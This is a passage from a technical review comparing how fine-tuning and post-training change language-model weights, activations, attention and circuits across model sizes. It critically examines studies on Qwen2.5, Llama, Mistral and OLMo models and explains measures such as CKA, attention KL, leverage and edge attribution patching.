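Debiased CKA removes the terms that cause the inflation. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix with others of up to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose towards 1 as the number of columns grew, while the debiased version stayed near zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where standard CKA rose even when the correspondence between two sets of representations was scrambled. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular debiased estimator can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample only some of the inputs and some of the units. Researchers can avoid this in language models by recording every unit in a layer. Murphy and colleagues also recommend recalculating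 CKA after shuffling the rows of one matrix, to see how much similarity remains when the prompts no longer match.

Attention needs a different measure, because each head produces a probability distribution over the tokens it can attend to. Attention KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the base model's distribution $p$ and the tuned model's distribution $q$ at the same position,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

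averaged over positions, prompts and heads. Width does not enter the formula, but sequence length can affect the result, since longer texts give each head more tokens to spread its attention over. The divergence also has no upper limit. If the base model puts nearly all of a head's attention on one token and the tuned model gives that token 0.1%, the KL is about 7. A few heads with drastic changes can therefore dominate the average, even if those heads have little effect on the model's output.

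### Training choices that vary with size

Developers may tune larger models more gently, and a shared learning rate affects wide models more strongly, so neither practice gives a fair comparison. Experiments on emergent misalignment have the same problem when researchers set the learning rate separately for each model. Sweeping several learning rates for each size and checking whether the ordering of the models stays the same is more informative.

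Models also differ in how well they do the task before fine-tuning. A larger base model that already does the task well may change less only because it has less to improve, so comparing total change can be misleading.

Billa measured the starting distance without training. He passed the same batches through a base model under its pretraining objective and a new one, recorded the gradient of each loss at the last layer, and calculated the Procrustes distance between the two sets of gradients. In eight of nine models, change was generally more concentrated towards the output when the objectives were further apart.

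Averages over layers are hard to compare between models of different depth. In Billa's experiments, the last layer accounted for 41% of the total CKA change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m and 98% in GPT-2 medium. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, and by the same amount in a 16-layer and a 32-layer model, the average change in the 32-layer model is half as large. Comparing layers at the same relative depth is better, though it still treats one layer of a deep model as equivalent to one layer of a shallow model.

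Models fine-tuned for the same number of epochs, or passes through the data, reach different levels of performance. One may still be improving while another's weights have kept changing long after its performance stopped improving. A fair comparison requires recording the amount of change and the performance throughout training, then comparing the models at points where they have the same performance or the same improvement over their base models.

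### Attention change in two Llama models

All of these problems apply to the finding by Li and colleagues, at the University of Liverpool, that attention KL was much larger in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B. They trained all the weights of both models with the same optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00002, but used different batch sizes and numbers of epochs. On sentiment data, they also used different maximum sequence lengths, 256 tokens for the 7B model and 512 for the 1B model.

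Their settings are detailed enough to calculate the number of optimiser steps. The table lists the step counts alongside how much each model's score improved over its base model's on the dataset used for fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Steps, 1B | Steps, 7B | Improvement, 1B | Improvement, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,400 | 1,900 | 22% | 96% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 930 | 2,500 | 34% | 91% |
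| SQuAD (questions) | 620 | 2,500 | 418% | 81% |
| CoQA (questions) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 203% | 6% |
| KDE4 (translation) | 2,500 | 3,400 | 188% | 10% |
| Tatoeba (translation) | 3,400 | 4,500 | 40% | 25% |

The 7B model took more steps than the 1B model on every dataset because its batches were smaller. It is also wider, so the same learning rate should have moved its weights further relative to their size. Neither difference explains why its attention patterns changed less. But it saw the data fewer times, with one pass through the translation data compared with three for the 1B model, and its smaller batches gave noisier gradients.

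How much each model had to improve explains only part of the gap. The 1B model had more to learn on question answering and translation, but the 7B model improved far more on sentiment. If the amount of improvement determined how much attention changed, the 7B model's attention should have changed more on sentiment. Li and colleagues report the KL ranges for each model as a whole. If those ranges also hold for the sentiment tasks, some other difference between the models must matter.

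Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B differ in several other ways. Meta pretrained the 7B model on about 2 trillion tokens and the 1B model on up to 9 trillion, which is about 25 times as many tokens per parameter. Meta made the 1B model by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model (removing parts of it) and training the result to match the predictions of larger models. The two models also have different vocabularies, and the 1B model has 16 layers while the 7B model has 32. If more pretraining tokens produced more reusable mechanisms, the 1B model should have changed less. It changed more, which could be because it has fewer parameters, because it was pruned, or because of something else that a comparison of two models can't isolate. The other two models in the study, GPT-2 Small and Qwen2-0.5B, belong to other families, so no two of the four differ only in size. Comparing models within one family, such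 as the different sizes of OLMo 2, removes more of these differences.

The KL values for the 1B model are also surprisingly large. An average of 7 to 10 means that the tuned heads typically gave almost no weight to the tokens that the base model attended to most. Yet for all four models, Li and colleagues found that CKA between the base and tuned versions stayed at roughly 0.7 to 0.9 even in the layers that changed most, which were in the last tenth of the network. Either the attention patterns changed drastically without changing the geometry of the activations much, or very small probabilities inflated the KL.

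More usefully, Li and colleagues located the mechanism for each task with edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection between components from the gradient of the task score and the change in activations when key words in the input are masked. They kept the 400 most important connections for each task. These connections alone preserved at least 90% of the model's performance. Replacing their activations with those from the masked input cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for the same number of random connections.

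These important connections were in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread much more evenly and often peaked in different layers. An average over all layers therefore mixes change in the task's mechanism with a large amount of change elsewhere. A large model could have a low average and still have changed the relevant components more than a small model did.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes the components it reuses, including ones that other tasks need. Training on one task usually made a model worse at an unrelated task, and the damage tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more important components. When the researchers froze the shared components and trained the rest, performance on the other task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases they tried, by 2% to 84%.

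### Equal steps in every layer

Billa's study is larger, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and it uses a control that bears directly on normalization. He measured the Procrustes distance between base and tuned activations at seven relative depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to its end, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, meaning that change increased towards the output.

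This could be a side effect of how training works. Later layers are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger gradients, so they may change more because they take larger steps. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every optimiser step, so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F}{\|W_\ell\|_F} = 0.001 \quad \text{for every layer } \ell.$$

The control changes only the length of each update. It equalises the size of each step, but not how far a layer ends up from its starting weights. Over 15,625 steps, a layer whose updates point in random directions ends up about 12.5% away from those weights, while one whose updates consistently point the same way ends up much further away.

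For continuing text, the objective closest to pretraining, the results for two families were:

| Model | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.197 | not run |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.147 | not run |

Under ordinary training, size made little difference. With equal steps, the slope fell by about two thirds from the smaller to the larger OPT model but rose from zero to 0.265 in Pythia. In OPT, each MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, whereas in Pythia attention and the MLP read the same input. Billa found that this difference predicted whether the slope persisted under the control at the smaller size, but not at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters. With two sizes per family, he could not tell how the slopes would change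 with further increases in size. Because of memory limits, he also used LoRA for the models above 2 billion parameters, so their ordinary-training results come from a different method.

The slope describes where change falls in the network, not how much change there is. Under ordinary training, Pythia-160m had an average Procrustes distance of 0.14 over the seven depths and a slope of 0.131. With equal steps, the average rose about fivefold to 0.71, while the slope fell to zero because the middle layers now changed most. Billa chose the step size of 0.001 to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, but for this model it produced much more. For the larger models he reports slopes rather than the distances behind them, so we can't tell from the study whether larger models changed less overall.

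Equal relative steps would not settle the question even with those distances. The smaller OPT and Pythia models are 768 units wide and the larger ones 2,048. If each step is rank one, a relative change of 0.001 has a spectral norm of about 0.028 in the narrower models and 0.045 in the wider ones, so it changes the activations aligned with it about 1.6 times as much in the wider models. A control for size would instead fix the ratio of each update's spectral norm to that of the weights. Billa suggests weighting the update by Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. This would equalise the effect on outputs more directly but require much more computation.

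## Measurements on released models: base and tuned versions within one family

Developers often release a base model together with its post-trained version, so anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other or run the same prompts through both. These pairs show the effects of full-scale post-training, which usually involves more data and more stages than is feasible in an academic experiment. The drawback is that developers seldom publish the learning rate, step count and data for each model size.

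### Weight changes from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters

For each of the eight pairs of base and instruct models, Wang calculated the relative weight change of every array of weights in a transformer block (one attention layer and one MLP), averaged the results within the block, and then averaged over blocks. A short normalisation vector counts as much in the block average as a matrix with millions of entries, so the values can differ from a single ratio taken over the whole model.

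| Model | Mean relative weight change | Range over blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004 to 0.01 |

These changes are all small compared with those from more pretraining. Further pretraining on code or mathematics changed the weights of Qwen2.5 models by at least 0.30 of their norm, and Shiromani measured 0.37 to 0.38 for two stretches of Olmo-3's pretraining. But post-training changed nearly every array. Only 2 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B were identical in the base and instruct versions, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B were.

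Wang also found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between base and instruct blocks in all eight models. This threshold is easy to pass, so it is weak evidence of strong preservation. If an update is perpendicular to the original weights and $r$ is the relative weight change, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so an update of 14% still gives 0.99. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B both exceed 0.99, although Llama changed 18 times as much.

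Only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 have more than one size from the same release, so they come closest in the table to pairs that differ only in size. In Llama-3.2, the change fell from 0.156 at 1 billion parameters to 0.110 at 3 billion. In Qwen2.5, it fell fourfold from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, then rose by about a third at 7 billion. Wang describes Qwen models below 1 billion parameters as changing three to four times as much as the larger ones, but that group contains only one model.

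The averages are also less precise than they look. An appendix to the paper gives different values for what it describes as the same quantity in three of the models: 0.016 for Mistral-7B, 0.007 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B. The two Mistral-7B values differ by a factor of 2.7, nearly as much as the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

Wang also tested the assumption behind the width correction, that an update's rank stays the same in wider models, by finding the lowest-rank matrix that reproduced each update to within 5% of its norm. At 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, storing that approximation took about 20% more space than storing the full matrix, so the updates were close to full rank at every size. Rounding probably accounts for some of this, because storing weights in bfloat16 adds an error of very roughly 0.15% of their norm, which is more than 5% of the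 update's norm in the 3B and 7B models. Still, the full correction is probably too strong, and the true drop from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 7B lies between the raw factor of three and the corrected factor of 1.5.

### How much the recipe matters

Wang lists model size, training method and release date as correlates of the amount of change. The strongest evidence for the effect of training method comes from successive releases at one size. The instruct version of Mistral-7B differed from its base by 0.140 in version 0.1 and by 0.006 in version 0.3, a 23-fold drop within a year with no change in size. For Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model, the difference fell from 0.610 in the first generation to 0.049 in the second. Llama's difference changed little, from 0.052 for Llama-2-7B to 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B. No size effect within a family is nearly as large as the Mistral or Gemma drop.

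Wang found larger changes in the Llama-3.2 models than in Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its developer tuned mostly on supervised examples. Wang attributes the difference to Llama's heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, surveyed the post-training of open models and chose Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the version with a change of 0.140, as a clean case of supervised tuning alone. This fits badly with Wang's explanation, because the two Mistral versions were both tuned mostly on supervised examples but their changes lie at opposite ends of the range.

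The other evidence comes from models with a checkpoint released after each training stage, which let Shiromani measure the stages separately. In Olmo-3, the supervised stage produced a change of about 0.15, far more than the preference-training stages did. Five runs of reinforcement learning straight from the base model moved the weights by only 0.0006 to 0.0015. If Meta's stages resembled these, the large changes in Llama-3.2 came from something other than preference training, most likely supervised tuning. Wang's broader reading still holds, but the type of training method predicts little about the size of the change. Learning rate, data volume and number of steps are more plausible causes.

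Repeating a fixed recipe changes the weights by nearly the same amount each time. Shiromani reran the published preference-training stage of OLMo-2-1B twice from its released starting checkpoint, with the data in different orders. The weights moved by 0.000859 and 0.000855 of their norm, compared with 0.000852 in the released model. A difference of even 20% between two released models is therefore unlikely to be due to data order.

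Wang's comparison with test scores also suggests that some families were trained more lightly. Across the eight models, those whose weights changed more tended to gain more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (correlation 0.82). Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama-3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points, while Mistral-7B and the two larger Qwen2.5 models gained nothing or lost up to 2 points. If these larger models had changed little because a small adjustment was enough to get the same benefit, their scores should have risen too. But eight models is a small sample, and post-training doesn't aim to raise MMLU scores.

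MMLU scores can also fail to reflect the effects of post-training. Wang replaced all 32 blocks of Mistral's instruct model with the base model's blocks, keeping only the instruct version's embeddings, final normalisation and output layer. The MMLU score went from 61.1 to 61.5, but on open-ended prompts the hybrid continued the text like a base model instead of following the instruction format. The weight change of 0.006 therefore accounted for much of the difference in behaviour between the instruct and base models.

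In a last experiment, Wang blended the base and instruct weights of one block at a time, in varying proportions, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the loss never rose by more than 0.006, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave similar results. In Llama-3.2-1B, blending the last block raised the loss by up to 2.76, which means the model gave the correct next token about a sixteenth of the probability it had before. The two small models are almost the same size, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain the Llama model's fragility.

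### Rescaled and rotated weights

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, examined the form of the update as well as its length. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and each singular value in $\Sigma$ is the factor by which the matrix scales an input direction when mapping it to the corresponding output direction. They divided each singular value of the tuned model by the corresponding one in the base model. A ratio of 1 means no change in scale.

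Their models include Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each with an instruct version from the same developer. Among all these studies, this is the best pair for comparing models that differ only in size. Across the seven types of matrix, the average tuned-to-base ratio lay between 0.902 and 0.908 in the 1.5B model and between 0.902 and 0.910 in the 7B model. Post-training therefore shrank the weights throughout the network by about a tenth at both sizes, which by itself implies a relative weight change of at least 0.09. By contrast, the ratio was about 0.996 in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.999 in that of Qwen2.5-14B.

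Weight decay, a standard training setting, could explain a shrinkage this uniform. It multiplies every weight by a number just below 1 at each step, which would produce this pattern over many steps. He and Cao connect the scaling with temperature, meaning how sharply a model concentrates its attention and its predictions. In either case, the equal ratios at 1.5B and 7B fit a shared training recipe better than an effect of model size.

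He and Cao also tested whether the pattern of singular values encodes anything the model learned in tuning. They replaced the 1.5B instruct model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at about 85%, and its score on harder problems fell from 65% to 62%. When they used singular values from a model with the same architecture but different pretraining, both scores dropped to zero.

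Most of what tuning taught therefore lies in the directions. He and Cao found that tuning rotates the left and right singular vectors of each matrix by nearly the same amount, and they conclude that post-training reorients bases that pretraining built. This would be strong evidence for reuse if the shared rotation were special to post-training. A short calculation suggests that it isn't. Add a small change $\Delta W$ to any matrix and let $E = U^\top \Delta W V$. To first order, the amounts by which vectors $i$ and $j$ mix on the left and on the right are

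$$\frac{\sigma_j E_{ij} + \sigma_i E_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2-\sigma_i^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sigma_i E_{ij} + \sigma_j E_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2-\sigma_i^2}.$$

The denominator makes mixing strongest between vectors whose singular values $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are close, and for those pairs the two expressions are almost equal. Any small random or learned update to a matrix with closely spaced singular values would therefore rotate the left and right singular vectors together. The finding confirms that post-training changes each matrix only slightly, which the norms already show. It does not establish whether the change adjusts an old mechanism or adds a new one.

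### Reasoning models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

DeepSeek made a series of reasoning models in six sizes by training existing open models on worked solutions from its larger model R1. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, subtracted the starting weights from the tuned ones. The output projection $W_O$, which turns the combined results of an attention layer's heads into the update for the residual stream, had the second-largest change of any matrix type at 1.5 billion parameters. At 14 and 32 billion, its change was at least twice that of any other type, and the effect was especially pronounced at 70 billion.

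Shao and Wu plot raw norms, which grow with matrix size, so the height of their curves cannot show whether a 70B model changed more than a 1.5B one. The starting points also differ. The smallest two are Qwen2.5-Math models, two are general Qwen2.5 models, and two are Llama models, of which the 70B one was already instruction-tuned. The plots do show how unevenly the change is spread within each model.

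He and Cao studied four of the same reasoning models, and their scaling ratios help explain the growing contrast. The table gives the change in scale after DeepSeek's training.

| Reasoning model | $W_O$ | The other six matrix types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | +36% | −2.8% to −4.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | +38% | −1.5% to −2.6% |
| Llama, 8B | +41% | −1.0% to +0.4% |
| Qwen, 14B | +40% | −0.6% to −1.4% |

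The output projection grew by a similar percentage in Qwen models of every size, while the rest of the network changed scale less in the larger models. This is the clearest case in released weights of larger models changing less under what appears to be the same recipe. However, the 14B model started from a different kind of base, and scale is only one part of an update. In the matrix that changed most, the larger models changed scale slightly more than the smaller ones.

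Shao and Wu argue that reasoning ability lies mainly in the output projection. They copied only that matrix from the 1.5B reasoning model into its base and tested the hybrid on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition. The base solved 2 problems, the hybrid 6 and the full reasoning model 7. When they copied the other attention matrices or the MLPs instead, the model solved none. At 7 billion parameters, the same transplant lengthened the answers but brought no notable improvement. Shao and Wu suspect that the normalisation layers of the two larger models had diverged too much for the transplant to work, but transplanting those layers as well did not help.

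They then trained Qwen2.5 instruct models on 1,000 worked solutions, letting only some parts change. At 32 billion parameters, tuning the output projections, normalisation, embeddings and output layer (about a tenth of the weights) matched full tuning on AIME, at 37%, but scored 52% against 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At 14 billion, AIME scores were again equal, and partial tuning scored 49% on GPQA against 53% for full tuning. Tuning a small part of the network is enough for much of the gain at both sizes, but four correct answers in 30 at 1.5B and a tie at 32B are weak evidence of where in the network reasoning happens.

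### Moving an update from one base model to another

If post-training adjusts mechanisms that a base model already has, the same weight update might work on a different base model with the same mechanisms. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Meta's models in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*. For both the 8 and 70 billion parameter models, they subtracted the Llama-3 base weights from the Llama-3 instruct weights and added the difference to the newer Llama-3.1 base, with no further training.

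| Test | 8B: Llama-3 instruct | 8B: 3.1 base plus difference | 70B: Llama-3 instruct | 70B: 3.1 base plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.5 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 72.3 | 81.5 | 83.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.4 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| API Bank (using software tools) | 48.9 | 51.9 | 85.2 | 82.9 |

Averaged over all 12 tests in the paper, the transplanted models reached about 102% of the Llama-3 instruct score at 8B and 100% at 70B, so the update transferred about equally well at both sizes. Cao and colleagues also predicted each transplanted model's score by taking the new base model's score and adding the old model's gain from tuning. The predictions explained over 99% of the variation at both sizes.

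This supports the idea that the update works with features the two base models share. However, the base models must be closely related. When Wang shuffled the order of the MLP's hidden units in one Qwen2.5 block without changing its output, the cosine similarity between its MLP weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Units in two separately trained networks would have no reason to line up, so adding one network's update to the other should produce nonsense. The transplant between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 doesn't, which suggests that they share much of their pretraining. Even then, a transplanted update could contain new mechanisms that read the same features.

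Cao and colleagues also found that updates to the feed-forward layers (MLPs) had larger norms than updates to attention, and inferred that these layers hold much of the learned knowledge. But an MLP in Llama-3-8B has about four times as many weights as the attention layer next to it, so if every weight moved by the same amount, the MLP's update would have about twice the norm.

### Updates that leave most stored weights the same

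Rounding also hides part of the change in released models. Shiromani counted the weights that looked unchanged after released preference-training stages. They made up 48% of the weights in OLMo-2-1B and 67% to 79% in three updates from Olmo-3 (7 billion parameters) and Tülu-3 (8 billion).

Among these four models, fine-tuning seems to change a smaller fraction of the weights in the larger ones. But that fraction also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which varied between the models. Shiromani's rerun of the OLMo-2-1B recipe left the same 48% of weights unchanged after rounding, so the recipe determines this fraction as closely as it determines the length of the update.

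The share of unchanged weights is also a poor guide to an update's effect on the model. The Tülu-3 update left 76% of the stored weights unchanged, yet its effect on predictions relative to a random update was the highest of any stage, at 22,570. Shiromani calls this ratio leverage. When Shiromani also erased the smaller changes, until 92% of the weights matched, the leverage stayed within 10%, so the few larger changes produced nearly all the effect. Miahi and Belilovsky's figure of about 99% unchanged weights per step of reinforcement learning likewise covered models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

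### Activations in the OLMo 2 family

Zhao and colleagues used OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute for AI released it in four sizes (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), each with a base version and a version that had only supervised tuning. They ran up to 1,000 examples from each of several test sets through both versions, averaged the activations over the tokens of each example, and compared the averages layer by layer.

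In the 32B model, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then dropped to about 0.94 at the end. Cosine similarity between the two versions' activations also fell in the last layers. The mean shift, the distance between the two versions' average activations, was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the final five layers. Zhao and colleagues describe the same general pattern of long stability and a sharp late change at all four sizes. They give values only for the 32B model, so it is unclear whether the drop becomes smaller as models grow.

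Even a full set of CKA values would need careful interpretation, because the study used standard CKA without debiasing. Under the approximation of Murphy and colleagues, random activations from 1,000 prompts would have a CKA of about 0.67 at the 1B model's width of 2,048, and 0.84 at the 32B model's width of 5,120. The bias is smaller for real activations, but it could still matter because the values here differ only in the second decimal place.

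The mean shift is not corrected for scale. Zhao and colleagues report that the largest singular value of the activations, which measures their overall size, rises above 500 in the last fifth of the network in both the base and the tuned model. The late jump may therefore come partly from larger activations, because the same proportional change in a larger activation produces a longer vector.

Averaging over tokens could hide changes that matter for alignment. If a refusal mechanism acts on the final token before the answer, that token would contribute only 1/200 of the average for a 200-token prompt. High CKA in the middle layers of the 32B model is therefore compatible with a large change at that token.

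For the weight measurements in the same study, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves on another dataset instead of using the released checkpoints. They recorded the norm of the update to the attention matrices without dividing it by the size of the weights. In the 13B model, the norm rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. These raw norms cannot be compared with those of a 1B model.

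Two of their experiments tested whether the late layers, where activations changed most, also account for tuning's effect on performance. In the first, they exchanged groups of layers between the 13B base and tuned models. Replacing the first or last fifth lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. They read this as evidence that the middle layers matter more, but a gain of 0.3 points is only 3 more correct answers per 1,000 questions.

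The second experiment, in which they trained LoRA updates in only some of the layers, gave clearer results. Training only the middle layers gave higher GSM8K scores than training all layers. The 7B model scored 37.5% against 28%, the 13B model 30% against 27%, and the 32B model 32% against 29%. Training only the last fifth of the 1B model's layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. As in the attention measurements of Li and colleagues, the location of the largest change poorly predicted where learning helped.

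### Scales for comparing models of different size

Relative weight change is not corrected for width, and CKA can saturate near 1. Two other measures better reflect how tuning changes what a model computes.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much of a response comes from fine-tuning, one prompt at a time. They run the tuned model, and at each layer $\ell$ they also feed its current activations $x_\ell$ to the corresponding layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pretraining component, $P_\ell = f^{\text{base}}_\ell(x_\ell)$. The fine-tuning component is whatever the tuned layer adds to it, $F_\ell = f^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(x_\ell) - f^{\text{base}}_\ell(x_\ell)$. The tuning contribution adds up each kind over all layers at the last token and compares the totals:

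$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\left\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\right\|}{\left\|\sum_\ell P_\ell\right\| + \left\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\right\|}.$$

The tuning contribution runs from 0, where tuning contributes nothing, towards 1. The two totals used to calculate it are vectors of the same dimension in the same model, so the effect of model width largely cancels. Strengthening the fine-tuning component by 25% in Llama-2-13B made the model agree with statements of Christian belief 24% more often, which shows that the component affects behaviour. In seven open models, three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) lowered the tuning contribution, and it was lower still when the jailbreak worked.

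This measure would suit the OLMo 2 family well, with each size run on the same prompts, but it wouldn't settle whether tuning reuses the base model's mechanisms. If tuning doubles the output of a circuit in the base model, the fine-tuning component equals that circuit's original output. A new circuit that wrote the same vector would give the same score.

Shiromani's leverage is the other candidate. For a small update, the KL divergence between a model's next-token predictions before and after is approximately

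$$\text{KL} \approx \rho \, c_{\text{rand}} \, r^2,$$

where $r$ is the relative weight change, $\rho$ is the leverage, and $c_{\text{rand}}$ is the cost per squared unit of a random update to the same model. Leverage was about 1 for stretches of pretraining and 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement learning. The formula turns this rate into a total. For Olmo-3's supervised stage, with a leverage of about 5, $\rho r^2$ is about 0.12. For Tülu-3's preference training, it is at most 0.023, since the weights moved by no more than 0.001. The supervised stage probably shifted predictions further, although the approximation becomes unreliable for an update as large as 15%.

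Shiromani also tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same recipe. At the same relative weight change, leverage was 4 to 6 times higher in the 7B model for supervised tuning and 1.1 to 2.7 times higher for preference training, so a unit of relative weight change had a more concentrated effect in the larger model. The 7B results come from one run per setting.

The rise in leverage might reflect better mechanisms to build on, but width predicts much of it. In a layer of width $n$, a rank-one update aligned with the activations has about $n$ times the squared effect of a random update with the same Frobenius norm. The 7B model is four times as wide as the 0.5B model, so leverage could rise fourfold without any difference in reuse. The ratio between the two models is near four for supervised tuning and lower for preference training.

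Comparing KL divergence on the same text avoids the problem, because the size of a model's output distribution doesn't depend on its width. Wang measured a weight change in Qwen2.5-7B about a third as large as in the 0.5B model. If a random update of a given size causes about the same KL divergence in both models, then this smaller change, combined with 4 to 6 times the leverage, would give the 7B model 0.4 to 0.7 times the KL divergence of the 0.5B model. That gap would be much smaller than the threefold gap in weight change.

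| Study | Sizes | Family | Measure | Normalized? | Size trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 0.5B, 3B, 7B | Qwen2.5 | Relative weight change | By weight norm, not width | Falls fourfold, then rises by a third |
| Wang | 1B, 3B | Llama-3.2 | Relative weight change | By weight norm, not width | Falls by 30% |
| He and Cao | 1.5B, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, instruct | Ratio of singular values | Yes | Flat |
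| He and Cao | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | Qwen, reasoning | Ratio of singular values | Yes | Less change in six matrix types, slightly more in $W_O$ |
| Shao and Wu | 1.5B to 70B | Qwen and Llama, reasoning | Norm of weight difference | No | $W_O$ stands out more; total change not tested |
| Cao and colleagues | 8B, 70B | Llama-3 and 3.1 | Test scores after moving the update | Relative to the original instruct model | Flat |
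| Shiromani | 0.5B, 7B | Qwen2.5 | Leverage at equal weight change | By random updates, not width | Rises |
| Shiromani | 1B, 7B, 8B | OLMo-2, Olmo-3, Tülu-3 | Share of stored weights unchanged | No | Higher at 7B and 8B, with different recipes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo 2 | CKA, cosine, mean shift | CKA and cosine only | Same late drop; its size not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo 2, own fine-tuning | Norm of attention updates | No | Not tested |
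| Nuti and colleagues | Seven models, including 13B | Several | Tuning contribution | Yes | Not tested |

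## Circuit studies: whether the same components do the work after fine-tuning

Circuit studies examine whether fine-tuning reuses the base model's mechanisms, a question that measurements on released models do not settle. They identify the components that carry out a task in the base model and in the tuned model, then compare the two sets.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first represent the model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects each node to every later node that can receive its output.

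Researchers next choose a task with a one-word answer and write prompts in pairs. In indirect object identification, a common test task, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". They measure performance as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

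Activation patching then measures how much one component matters:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the logit gap falls.

If the gap collapses, the component carries information needed for the task. To test a single edge, the researcher sends the saved output to only one later component and the clean output to the others. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) explains that researchers don't set the output to zero because such activations never occur in normal use, so a drop in performance might only show that the input was strange.

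Patching takes one run of the model per edge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, on the order of 10,000. Edge attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_{v}\, m,$$

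where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the performance measure $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. The first factor is how much the output of $u$ changes, and the second is how sensitive performance is to a change arriving at $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every edge.

The estimate assumes that performance responds linearly. If the response has levelled off where the researcher takes the gradient, an important edge can score near zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points on the straight path between the corrupted and clean inputs, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. Most recent studies use this version.

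The researcher ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top ones. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses absolute values so that the circuit also includes edges that hurt performance. Finally, the researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit and measures faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because it can miss heads that take over only when others fail and that look unimportant in the intact model.

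### Comparing two circuits

The simplest comparison counts shared heads or edges. Researchers often report the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

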